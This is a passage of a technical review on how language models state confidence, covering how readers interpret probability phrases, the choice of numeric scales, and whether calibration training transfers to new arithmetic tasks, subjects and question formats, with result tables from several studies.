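A model trained with the first table writes "likely" for answers with about an 80% chance of being right, but a reader who follows the second table takes the word to mean about 63%. Chaudhry and colleagues' tests couldn't detect this problem because they converted the phrases back into numbers with the same table used to write them.

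Phrases also offer fewer levels than percentages, but this does much less harm than readers misjudging what a phrase means. The widest range in the first table, "chances are about even", runs from 40% to 62%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly over a range of width $w$, replacing each with the midpoint adds $w^2/12$ to the average Brier score, or about 0.004 here. A reader who misjudges a well-calibrated phrase by $d$ adds $d^2$. An error of 18 points therefore adds 0.032, eight times as much.

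Studies of readers suggest that errors of this size are common. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) draws on earlier surveys, including one from 1982 in which the middle half of readings of "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe.

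Whole sentences produce a similar spread. In examples from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated how confident a sentence sounded on a scale from 0 to 100. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" got ratings from 45 to 65. An unhedged statement about where two people first met got 70 to 85. Readers may therefore take a guess with no confidence phrase as fairly reliable.

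*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 language models to assign probabilities to 11 of these expressions. The models gave higher probabilities than people do, with the largest gap for "possible". A model that chooses phrases by these probabilities could write "possible" about a claim it rates as fairly likely, and leave readers too doubtful. A fixed table that matches phrases to probabilities avoids this, but readers still have to interpret each phrase as the table defines it. Printing the percentage next to the phrase would be a simple remedy.

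### Choosing a numerical scale

Percentages are clearer to the reader than words, but models use few different ones. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, prompted six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common made up 78% to 92% of its replies.

They then tried other scales and measured metacognitive efficiency, which is roughly how much of the available information about correctness the confidence captures, with 1 meaning all of it. A scale from 0 to 20 did better than 0 to 100 for every model, including a seventh added for this comparison. GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. A scale from 60 to 100 did worse still, because the models kept giving numbers near 100, and GPT-5.2 fell to 0.69.

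The preference for round numbers persisted on scales with unusual endpoints. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, about 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave a number clearly outside the range in 21% of its replies.

The gains from the 0–20 scale are small, between 0.03 and 0.08. They also depend on a measure that counts confidence as high only above 90% or 95%, so a shift in the numbers a model gives most often can change the result. None of the models had been trained on the new scales.

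### Long answers with many claims

A paragraph about a composer may contain a dozen claims, and a single percentage can't express the model's confidence in each of them. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge such a paragraph by the forecasts readers make from it. A reader sees the paragraph and a related question, sets aside any prior knowledge, and gives each possible answer a probability. The model is calibrated if the readers' forecasts are calibrated, meaning, for example, that when readers give their preferred answer a 70% chance, it is right 70% of the time.

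This definition covers numbers, phrases and lists of alternatives without a conversion table, because a phrase means whatever readers take it to mean. It also ties calibration to decisions, since a doctor who reads that a diagnosis has a 60% chance of being correct can weigh the treatment against the other possibilities.

In the first stage of training, Llama 2 7B wrote several paragraphs in response to each request. Another model merged them into one and added confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. Llama then learned to write such paragraphs through supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded Llama with the logarithm of the probability that a reader gave to the correct answer. The reward was −0.22 if the reader gave that answer a probability of 80%, and −1.61 if the probability was 20%. Language models simulated human readers during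 training.

The table shows results with a simulated reader. SciQ contains science exam questions and BioASQ biomedical ones, and the training used neither.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Accuracy, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, SciQ | ECE, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers only | 63.3% | 0.367 | 0.439 | 0.620 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on merged paragraphs | 61.0% | 0.166 | 0.313 | 0.389 |
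| The same, then reinforcement learning on forecasts | 64.7% | 0.108 | 0.213 | 0.342 |

In the first row, ECE almost exactly equals the share of wrong answers on each set, because the paragraphs expressed no doubt and left the reader nearly certain every time. Supervised fine-tuning on the merged paragraphs accounts for more than half of the total improvement on all three sets.

Human readers gave similar results on TriviaQA. But many of the model's statements were plain percentages, which are hard to misread, so this is weak evidence that simulated readers understand vaguer phrases the way people do.

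*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) expresses confidence as a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence, instead of in phrases. This lets a program hide or check the doubtful sentences, though a reader can't tell which claim within a sentence is in doubt. A fact-checking model scored each sentence by comparing it with web pages. In the supervised version, Llama 3 8B learned to copy those scores. Another version learned to prefer replies with those scores over replies with the same sentences but random scores.

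On biographies, which were not in the training set, the supervised model had a calibration error of 26.1 points, compared with 6.1 for the preference-trained model. The models differed less in ranking, with correlations between confidence and factual accuracy of 0.59 for the supervised model and 0.67 for the preference-trained one. The supervised model had learned fairly well which sentences should get lower confidence, but the numbers it gave were poorly calibrated.

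One example suggests a reason. After a correct sentence about King's College, Cambridge, the supervised model's most probable score was 10, but its second choice was 0. A third version, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate scores, ranked the scores 10, 9, 8, 7 and so on. Zhang and colleagues also tried a loss for the supervised model that treats the scores as quantities, but it didn't improve the results.

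## Does confidence learned on one kind of arithmetic hold on another?

Confidence training is most useful if it carries over to questions unlike those in the training set. Lin and colleagues ran the first direct test of this in 2022. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with many right answers. GPT-3 is long out of date, but arithmetic suits the test well because a program can generate as many problems as needed, of a chosen kind and difficulty, and mark every answer.

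### An earlier attempt with two models

In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020), Mielke, Szlam and colleagues had already tried to match how confident a chatbot sounded to how accurate it was. The chatbot, Facebook's BlenderBot, answered only 4.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and only 13.7% of its confident-sounding answers were right.

They trained a small network, the calibrator, to predict from the chatbot's internal states whether an answer was correct. They also fine-tuned the chatbot to rephrase its answers in a confident or doubtful tone on command. The system chose the confident tone when the calibrator's estimate was above 37.5%. After this, 38.9% of the confident answers were right, but only 72 of 3,793 replies sounded confident, down from 1,062. The number of confident right answers therefore fell from about 145 to 28.

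The calibrator supplied the estimate for BlenderBot, which learned only to change its tone. GPT-3 had to produce its own estimate as text. The 2022 preprint's claim that GPT-3 was the first model to do this is based on that difference. Lin and colleagues left the claim out of the abstract of the journal version.

### One label for each type of problem

The test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 arithmetic tasks, most of them divided into types by the number of digits and by whether large numbers contain commas. A problem's type predicts GPT-3's accuracy well. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model got 25% to 26% of four-digit sums and differences right, but only 9% to 10% of five-digit ones.

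The training set covers 109 types of addition, subtraction, rounding and number sequence. For each type, the program generated 100 random questions, and GPT-3 answered each one once under greedy decoding. The percentage it got right became the label for all 100:

$$\hat{p}_T = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{q \in T} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{answer to } q \text{ is correct}\bigr]$$

The success rate in later work comes from asking one question many times, whereas this label comes from asking many similar questions once each. It avoids the mismatch between random samples and greedy answers, and with 100 questions its standard error is at most five points. But every question of a type gets the same label, however easy it is and whether or not GPT-3 got it right. Lin and colleagues give these examples of answers and labels:

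| Question | GPT-3's answer | Correct? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 517 − 898 | −381 | Yes | 67% |
| 877 + 47 | 924 | Yes | 59% |
| 7 less than 58 | 51 | Yes | 44% |
| 57368 rounded to the nearest 100 | 57,400 | Yes | 19% |
| 247 less than 4895 | 2352 | No | 0% |

Taking 7 from 58 is easier than taking 898 from 517, but its confidence label is lower because GPT-3 did worse on questions of the form "7 less than 58". The paper acknowledges this flaw and gives the example of 10 × 10 = 100, which could get a low label because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3.

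A second version of the training replaced the percentage with one of five words, each covering a 20-point range. Arbitrary first names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest", so the results for words are based on the names. The model had to learn what each name meant from the labels alone.

### Stopping before the model fits the labels

Labelling by type also affects how long to train, because further training can worsen the Brier score. If GPT-3 gets one of two questions of the same type right, both are labelled 50%. A model that stated 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one would have a perfect Brier score of 0, but further training would push both figures toward 50%, where the score is 0.25.

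Lin and colleagues saw signs of this during training. The model kept fitting the labels more closely, but its squared error against the actual outcomes levelled off or rose, even on the training questions. They used only the training set to decide when to stop, which was after about 2,700 of the roughly 10,000 examples. More training did not improve calibration on the test sets either.

This pattern gives a hint about what the model knew. For questions of one type, with stated confidence $s$ and outcome $C$ (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), the average squared error is

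$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s - C)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(s - \hat{p}_T)^2\bigr] + \hat{p}_T(1 - \hat{p}_T) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s, C)$$

The first term on the right is the distance from the label, and the second is fixed. The covariance is positive if the model states higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones of the same type. If the distance from the label keeps shrinking while the total stops falling, the covariance must be shrinking too. In that case, GPT-3 began with some information about individual answers, and training on the labels was removing it. This inference is not strict, because fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, which can fall even when the squared distance does not.

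### Results on unfamiliar problems

One test set, Multiply-divide, contains multiplication, division, remainders, percentages and fractions. The other, Multi-answer, contains requests such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". GPT-3's answers stayed the same, so only its confidence could improve.

The table gives the mean squared error, which is the Brier score times 100, and the calibration gap in percentage points. The gap is a form of ECE in which every bin holds the same number of answers. Lower is better for both. The constant guess is the single percentage that scores best on the training set.

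| Source of confidence | Squared error, many answers | Gap, many answers | Squared error, multiply-divide | Gap, multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to state a number | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Trained to state a word | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Token probability of "True", trained | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
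| Constant guess | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

For the fourth row, the researchers trained GPT-3 to write "True" after a right answer and "False" after a wrong one, then used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence.

The constant guess's scores also show how hard each set was for GPT-3. The guess's gap is the difference in accuracy between the training set and the test set, and its squared error depends only on that gap and the test accuracy. These two scores imply that GPT-3 got about 26% of the training questions right, 18% of the multiply-divide questions and 57% of the many-answer questions. To stay calibrated on the many-answer set, GPT-3 had to give higher confidence than in training because these questions were much easier for it.

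The number version's confidence partly transferred. It was still underconfident, but its squared error was 22.0, far below the constant's 34.1. It was even below the 24.5 that someone who knew the true accuracy on these questions would get by always stating 57%. This is the experiment's best evidence that trained confidence can transfer.

On multiplication and division, the same model did no better than the constant on squared error, and its gap was more than twice as wide. It must have been overconfident on some of these problems. Even a model that always stated 0% would have had a gap of only about 18 points, because only 18% of the answers were right. But the model's confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some degree, because it matched the constant's squared error despite a much worse gap. Lin and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure how well it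 did so.

The word version reversed the pattern, doing worse on many-answer questions and better on multiplication and division. The paper concludes that numbers and words perform similarly, but their squared errors on many-answer questions differ by seven points. Because two ways of writing the same labels gave such different results, a single score is weak evidence for claims about transfer. Averaging the model's five most probable confidence tokens, instead of taking the top one, reduced the number version's squared error only from 22.0 to 21.5 on many-answer questions and from 15.5 to 15.0 on multiplication and division.

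### Training on the harder problems

Lin and colleagues also reversed the experiment, training on multiplication and division and testing on the other two sets.

| Source of confidence | Squared error, add-subtract | Gap, add-subtract | Squared error, many answers | Gap, many answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to state a number | 17.0 | 9.9 | 36.3 | 40.7 |
| Trained to state a word | 16.4 | 6.8 | 30.5 | 30.2 |
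| Token probability of the answer, no training | 15.5 | 14.3 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
| Token probability of "True", trained | 17.3 | 15.0 | 43.9 | 49.9 |
| Constant guess | 20.1 | 8.5 | 40.1 | 39.5 |

Confidence transferred fairly well to addition and subtraction, where GPT-3's accuracy was only about eight points higher than in training. On many-answer questions, the gap between the number version's stated confidence and its accuracy rose to 40.7 points, slightly worse than the constant guess and clearly worse than the untrained token probabilities. If the model was underconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 17%, while it answered 57% of the questions correctly. In that case, it had mostly learned how often it was right in training, since 17% is close to its accuracy on the training problems.

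The paper describes this as generalising reasonably well, because the trained model still had a lower squared error than the alternatives. But always stating 50% would have given a squared error of 25.0, lower than both the number version (36.3) and the word version (30.5).

The training labels explain much of the failure. GPT-3 did so badly on multiplication and division that percentages above 50% rarely appeared in the training set, yet most types of many-answer question called for them. The researchers also suspected that the trained model would write a number such as "96%" only if that exact number had appeared in training. Ordinary fine-tuning ignores the order of numbers, so examples labelled 20% and 40% don't teach the model to write 80%. A scale of five words has fewer gaps, which may be why the word version lost less in the reversed experiment. Averaging over tokens can produce values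 between the trained ones, but it can't raise confidence above the highest number the model will write.

Adding easier problems would fill in the upper part of the scale, but the model also has to learn when to use high numbers. The original training set included labels such as 59% and 67%, and the model was still underconfident by 16 points.

A similar imbalance appears without any fine-tuning. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) used isotonic regression to predict a model's accuracy from its token probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B got 82% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems right, but only 35% of those in GSMHard, a harder set. For Llama, a curve fitted on GSM8K lowered ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, while one fitted on GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. For Qwen3-4B, the GSM8K curve lowered ECE on GSMHard by 0.034, and the GSMHard curve raised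 ECE on GSM8K by 0.242.

This is probably because the raw token probabilities were too high on both sets. A correction learned on easy problems lowers them too little for hard ones but still helps, while one learned on hard problems lowers them too much for easy ones and makes calibration worse. A simpler correction formula slightly improved Qwen's ECE when learned on hard problems and applied to easy ones, so the harm isn't inevitable. Ma and colleagues recommend matching the calibration data to the difficulty of the questions the model will face, which is hard when nobody knows what users will ask.

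### Whose uncertainty did GPT-3 state?

Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 was expressing uncertainty it already had about its own answers. Calibrated confidence on new problems doesn't establish this by itself, since a model could also be well calibrated by learning which kinds of arithmetic are generally hard. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) raises the same concern about its own results. Its models were trained to predict whether they could answer a question, but they might have been learning how hard a question is in general instead of whether they themselves knew the answer.

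GPT-3 may have just learned to write out its token probabilities. The paper's first argument against this is that the trained confidence did much better on questions with many correct answers. But token probabilities are at a disadvantage on those questions, because a model asked for a prime number divides its probability among many correct answers, much as it does among different wordings of a single answer. On multiplication and division, where almost every question has one correct answer, the untrained token probabilities had a lower squared error than either trained version.

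The paper also argues that the two kinds of confidence tended to go wrong on different types of multiplication and division problems. Their errors were only moderately correlated. This makes it unlikely that the model simply copied its token probabilities, although it could have used them along with other information. Copying them would have given better results on these problems.

The researchers checked whether a few surface features could explain the results. They fitted a logistic regression to the same training labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. They also used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict correctness from an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes to represent a text. They compared both methods with the word version of the trained model.

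| Source of confidence | Squared error, many answers | Gap, many answers | Squared error, multiply-divide | Gap, multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained to state a word | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Regression on surface features | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Probe on embeddings | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

On many-answer questions, the trained model's squared error is only 0.7 points lower than the regression's, though its gap is clearly smaller. On multiplication and division, it does better on both measures. The number version does much better than the regression on many-answer questions, with a squared error of 22.0, but its gap of 19.0 on multiplication and division is slightly worse. So neither version clearly beats the regression on every measure.

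The regression was also at a disadvantage because it was fitted only to addition and subtraction, which gave it no information that multiplication is harder or that naming a number below 100 is easy. GPT-3 could have learned both from the large amount of text about arithmetic in its training data. Its better result shows that it used more than digit counts and operators, but general knowledge about arithmetic, rather than self-knowledge, could account for the difference.

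A stronger control would train a different language model on GPT-3's labels. If it predicted GPT-3's mistakes equally well, we would not need to suppose that GPT-3 was using its own uncertainty. Mielke and colleagues had run a control of this kind on the chatbot BlenderBot, fine-tuning BERT, a separate Google model, to predict from the text alone whether BlenderBot's answers were right. BERT's ECE was 0.016, compared with 0.018 for the calibrator that used BlenderBot's internal states. A calibrator that used BlenderBot's internal states for the question, but not for its answer, did nearly as well. Most of BlenderBot's answers were wrong, which makes a low ECE easy to reach, but BERT also matched the full calibrator on a measure that penalises confident mistakes on individual answers.

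Further evidence comes from GPT-3 without fine-tuning. Each prompt contained a test question and up to 50 random examples from the addition and subtraction set, each with an answer and a confidence label. The model's confidence was taken as the average of its five most probable confidence tokens. It was poorly calibrated with a few examples, began to improve at 25, and at 50 was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning on some 2,700. Fifty examples can cover only a small fraction of the problem types, so GPT-3 probably had useful features already and needed the examples only to learn how to use those features. The features could still concern the difficulty of arithmetic in general. Fifty examples are also enough to show roughly how often the answers are right, and that longer numbers go with lower confidence.

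The embedding probe was meant to show that such features existed before the confidence training, but its results hardly support this. Its squared error was slightly lower than the constant guess's on both test sets, but its gap on multiplication and division was 14.2, compared with 8.5 for the constant. The embeddings also came from a different version of GPT-3, fine-tuned to judge whether texts have similar meanings. The researchers expected the original model to give similar results but didn't test this. The paper calls the evidence tentative.

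Later work on another model gives better evidence that a network can contain signs of its own arithmetic errors. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) examined Google's Gemma 2 2B as it added pairs of three-digit numbers. The probes read the model's internal activity at the equals sign, just before it wrote its answer. Most predicted whether the first digit would be right with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Other probes could recover the correct first digit even when the model was about to write a wrong one.

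General difficulty is a less likely explanation here. In an early layer of the network, probes could read the digits of both numbers almost perfectly, but the error probes were no better than chance. The error probes became accurate only in the later layers, where the network works out its answer. Without further training, they were also about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems that needed only addition. Sun and colleagues found similar results for subtraction but did not test multiplication or division, so the experiment doesn't show whether the signal carries over to the operations on which GPT-3's stated confidence did worst.

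## Does it hold on new subjects and new ways of asking?

The GPT-3 tests used different kinds of arithmetic but no other subject. People ask the same model about subjects such as medicine and law, and they may ask about its confidence in ways the training didn't cover. Steyvers and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to test both new subjects and new ways of asking about confidence.

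### Three datasets for training, three more for testing

The training questions came from GSM8K, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options. The labels were mapped scores, like those of Hager and colleagues, but written as numbers and based on ten samples per question. Each dataset had its own mapping. On MMLU-Pro, when eight of the ten samples agreed, the label might be only about 35%.

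The researchers evened out the distribution of consistency scores by dropping many questions on which all ten samples agreed, which made both the training and the test questions harder. GPT-4.1 mini's most frequent answer was right on 54% of all MMLU-Pro questions but on only 31% of those in the reduced test set. Accuracy fell from 46% to 23% on GSM8K and from 84% to 56% on TriviaQA. The GSM8K scores are low for such a capable model, probably because it had to answer with only a whole number and couldn't write out its working first.

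The table compares GPT-4.1 mini before and after training on all three datasets together. The last three rows are benchmarks it did not train on.

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 30 → 33 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 |
| GSM8K | 21 → 20 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 49 → 48 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 81 → 78 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
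| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 69 → 68 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58 → 62 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |

Training on one dataset at a time worked about as well on new questions from the same dataset, lowering ECE from 0.41–0.75 to 0.04–0.08.

The gains were much smaller on the other three benchmarks. AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.06 on each, compared with 0.11 to 0.24 on the familiar datasets. ECE fell in medicine and law but nearly doubled on TruthfulQA, so the average improvement was only 0.03. Llama's ECE fell further, from 0.27 to 0.09 in medicine and from 0.34 to 0.08 in law, but rose from 0.08 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA.

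Medicine and law were also not entirely new subjects, because the model had seen some confidence labels for health and law questions from MMLU-Pro. The tests did use unfamiliar material, such as clinical cases and legal citations.

### Better ranking with worse percentages

Before training, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy and ECE added up to 0.91 or 0.92 on all three new benchmarks. We would expect this if the model stated about 91% confidence on average on each benchmark and was overconfident throughout. Its ECE was low on TruthfulQA mainly because it got 81% of those questions right.

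Training on hard questions lowers the model's stated confidence. The training labels averaged only about a third, judging by accuracy on the matching test questions. Lower confidence helps in law, where the model had been about 33 points too confident, but can easily make it underconfident on TruthfulQA, where it had been only about 10 points too confident.

Steyvers and colleagues don't say whether the trained model was overconfident or underconfident on TruthfulQA, but their figures suggest it was underconfident. Its accuracy was 78% and its ECE was 0.18, so its average stated confidence would have been 96% if it was overconfident throughout, which is higher than before training, or 60% if it was underconfident throughout. The number of options may have contributed. A confidence of 20% makes sense for a question with ten options, but questions in this version of TruthfulQA have only two,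 and a model that gives its answer less than a 50% chance should choose the other one.

The ranking can improve even as ECE gets worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and states 90% confidence every time. Its ECE is 0.10 and its AUROC is 0.5. After training, it states 70% for 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 45% for the other 40, of which 26 are right. Both figures are 20 points too low, so ECE has doubled to 0.20. But right answers now tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so AUROC has risen to 0.69.

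Adding 20 points would correct the percentages in this example, but finding the right correction for a new subject requires questions from that subject with known answers. Shen measured how much the correction varies across question sets for models without confidence training, using a method called temperature scaling. A temperature of 1 leaves confidence unchanged, and higher values pull it toward 50%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. With the usual formula, a stated 90% would become 91% on the science questions and 56% on TruthfulQA.

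Other kinds of confidence estimate show the same split. *TRACE* (2026) fitted an estimator to a model's token probabilities on three tasks and applied it to a fourth. The estimator's ranking of answers transferred better than its probabilities did, and its Brier scores worsened most where the share of correct answers was very different from the share in training.

The mapping from consistency to accuracy probably limits transfer too. When Steyvers and colleagues trained on the raw consistency scores instead, ECE on the familiar datasets was 0.23 to 0.40, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 with the mapping. AUROC changed by at most 0.03, so the mapping greatly improves calibration but barely affects discrimination. However, the mapping differs between datasets. Before the researchers removed any questions, consistency scores had an ECE of 0.29 on MMLU-Pro and 0.08 on TriviaQA, so agreement among samples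 matched accuracy much more closely on trivia. A model that wasn't trained on medical cases has to apply a mapping it learned from other subjects.

The researchers also added random noise of up to five points to each label, to discourage the model from memorising a few values. On TriviaQA, the model used 81 different confidence values when trained with noise and 12 when trained without it. The extra values made little difference to the accuracy of the percentages (average ECE was 0.04 with noise and 0.05 without) or to ranking (AUROC was 0.76 with noise and 0.77 without).

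### How broad and how large the training set must be

Training on a single dataset transferred less reliably. These are the results for GPT-4.1 mini.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.75 → 0.16 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.41 → 0.04 |
| GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.61 → 0.08 |
| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.41 → 0.10 |
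| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.20 |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.75 → 0.38 |

ECE fell every time, but that is easy to achieve when a model starts out more than 40 points too confident and the test questions are hard. AUROC is better evidence, and it rose by at most 0.10 and fell once. Calibration transferred best from MMLU-Pro, perhaps because it covers 14 fields. Accuracy was stable elsewhere in the study, but training on trivia alone reduced it from 21% to 6% on GSM8K.

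Two studies of confidence estimates taken from inside the network also found poor transfer between distant subjects. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), training on the correctness of trivia answers beat other methods on trivia but lost its advantage on biomedical questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that transfer worked between similar datasets but was inconsistent between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

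An earlier experiment with a broader training set had more success. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) drew about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. They used Llama 2 and Mistral models, which are now long out of date. They fine-tuned a copy of each model to read a question and the original model's answer, then choose "yes" or "no" to say whether the answer was correct. They used the probability of "yes" as the confidence instead of training the model to state it.

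About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat methods that used prompting or repeated sampling. More examples kept helping, but the gains shrank after about 5,000. The training also needed a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions. The penalty lowered average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 and barely changed AUROC. These numbers help estimate how much grading is needed, but a model that has to write its confidence as text may need more examples.

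Kapoor and colleagues tested several kinds of transfer:

- **Subject:** The training set contained almost no social science, but the estimates were about as good on MMLU's social science questions as on its other subjects.
- **Format:** Models trained on multiple-choice questions often beat the untrained baseline on open-ended ones, and the reverse, although moving from multiple choice to open-ended questions was harder. A small classifier attached to an unchanged network did not make that move successfully.
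- **Questions without an answer:** The trained models gave lower confidence to unanswerable questions than the untrained models did.
- **Other models:** A trained Mistral 7B judged Llama 2 7B's answers better than a trained Llama 2 7B did.

Kapoor and colleagues' format result is clearer than the one from Cacioli's test of Gemma on multiple-choice questions, where changes in how the model wrote its answers made the comparison harder to interpret. But Kapoor and colleagues used the same confidence question in all their tests, asking whether the answer was correct.

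### Choosing between two questions

Steyvers and colleagues also changed how the model is asked about its confidence. In their second task, the model reads two questions, names the one it is more likely to answer correctly, and then answers both. For training, the program made 2,000 pairs from each dataset and marked the question with the higher consistency score as the right choice, without including any confidence numbers.

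The researchers scored the choices in two ways. The first score is the share of pairs in which the model picks the question with the higher consistency score. The second is limited to pairs in which the model answers one question correctly and the other incorrectly, and is the share in which it picks the one it got right. Chance is 0.5 for both.

Training GPT-4.1 mini on this task raised the first score by 0.12 on familiar datasets and by 0.07 on the new benchmarks. The second score rose by about 0.05 on both, but it went from 0.66 to 0.80 in medicine and fell from 0.70 to 0.66 in law. The model improved more at predicting its consistency than its correctness, as we would expect from the labels.

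Training GPT-4.1 mini to state confidence did not improve its choices between questions on the new benchmarks, even though a model that would state 80% for one question and 40% for another has the information it needs to choose between them. The first score fell by 0.02 and the second didn't change. Training on choices didn't improve stated confidence either, as the table shows. Each cell gives AUROC and then ECE for stated confidence.

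| Test set | Model | Untrained | Trained to state confidence | Trained to choose | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.15 |
| LegalBench | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.15 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 / 0.08 | 0.67 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.15 | 0.63 / 0.18 |
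| MetaMedQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.54 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.09 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.05 |
| LegalBench | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 / 0.34 | 0.64 / 0.08 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.71 / 0.03 |

Training on choices did not change ECE, which is unsurprising because the model never saw a percentage during that training. The lack of any gain in AUROC is harder to explain. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two tasks separately instead of using one shared estimate of uncertainty.

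The tasks also differ in timing, which could produce the same result. The model states a percentage after giving its answer, but it chooses between two questions before answering either, so it can use its answer as evidence only in the first task. A fairer test would have the model answer both questions before choosing.

Training on both tasks improved stated confidence on the new benchmarks. GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC was 0.03 higher and its ECE 0.04 lower than after training on stated confidence alone. Its choices also improved, from 0.67 to 0.73 on the first score. Llama's stated confidence improved about as much on average, but its choices got slightly worse, from 0.69 to 0.66, and its AUROC on TruthfulQA fell. Neither model's ECE on TruthfulQA returned to its untrained level. The joint training set was larger, so part of the gain could come from extra training rather than the mix of tasks.

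Someone who only wants to know which of two answers to trust can ask for the confidence in each separately and compare the numbers, instead of asking a model to choose. GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC, which measures how often this works, was 0.73 on TruthfulQA and 0.75 in medicine. The model trained to choose picked correctly in 56% of its pairs on TruthfulQA and 80% in medicine, so neither approach was better on both. The comparison is rough because the choice test left out pairs with equal consistency scores.

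### When someone fine-tunes the model again

A company may take a model with calibrated confidence and fine-tune it for translation or for its own documents. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured how such training affects the confidence a model states when simply asked. On TruthfulQA, ordinary supervised fine-tuning generally worsened the Brier score, raising it by 0.147 in one case. A method that adjusts the size of the training steps limited that increase to 0.091.

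*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) studied 12 confidence scores, computed from token probabilities or from agreement among samples, across six models and three tasks: translation, answering questions about a passage, and school mathematics. Fine-tuning made the scores worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. The paper calls this a change in calibration, but it measures only how well a score ranks outputs by quality, which is closer to discrimination.

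The near-even split is less informative than it looks because the count treats a lower result as worse for all 12 scores, even though some rise with confidence and others fall with it. Average token probability and average token entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, gave almost exactly opposite results, so whenever one counted as better, the other counted as worse. Average token probability alone improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in mathematics.

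The paper's analysis of individual answers gives clearer evidence that further training tended to raise token probabilities whether or not the answers improved. When Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about a passage, 51% of its answers became more confident but worse between the first and last rounds of training, while only 12% became less confident but better. A developer should therefore check confidence again after any fine-tuning. Neither study started with a model trained to state calibrated confidence, so neither shows how well the effects of that training would last through further training.

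### Newer models

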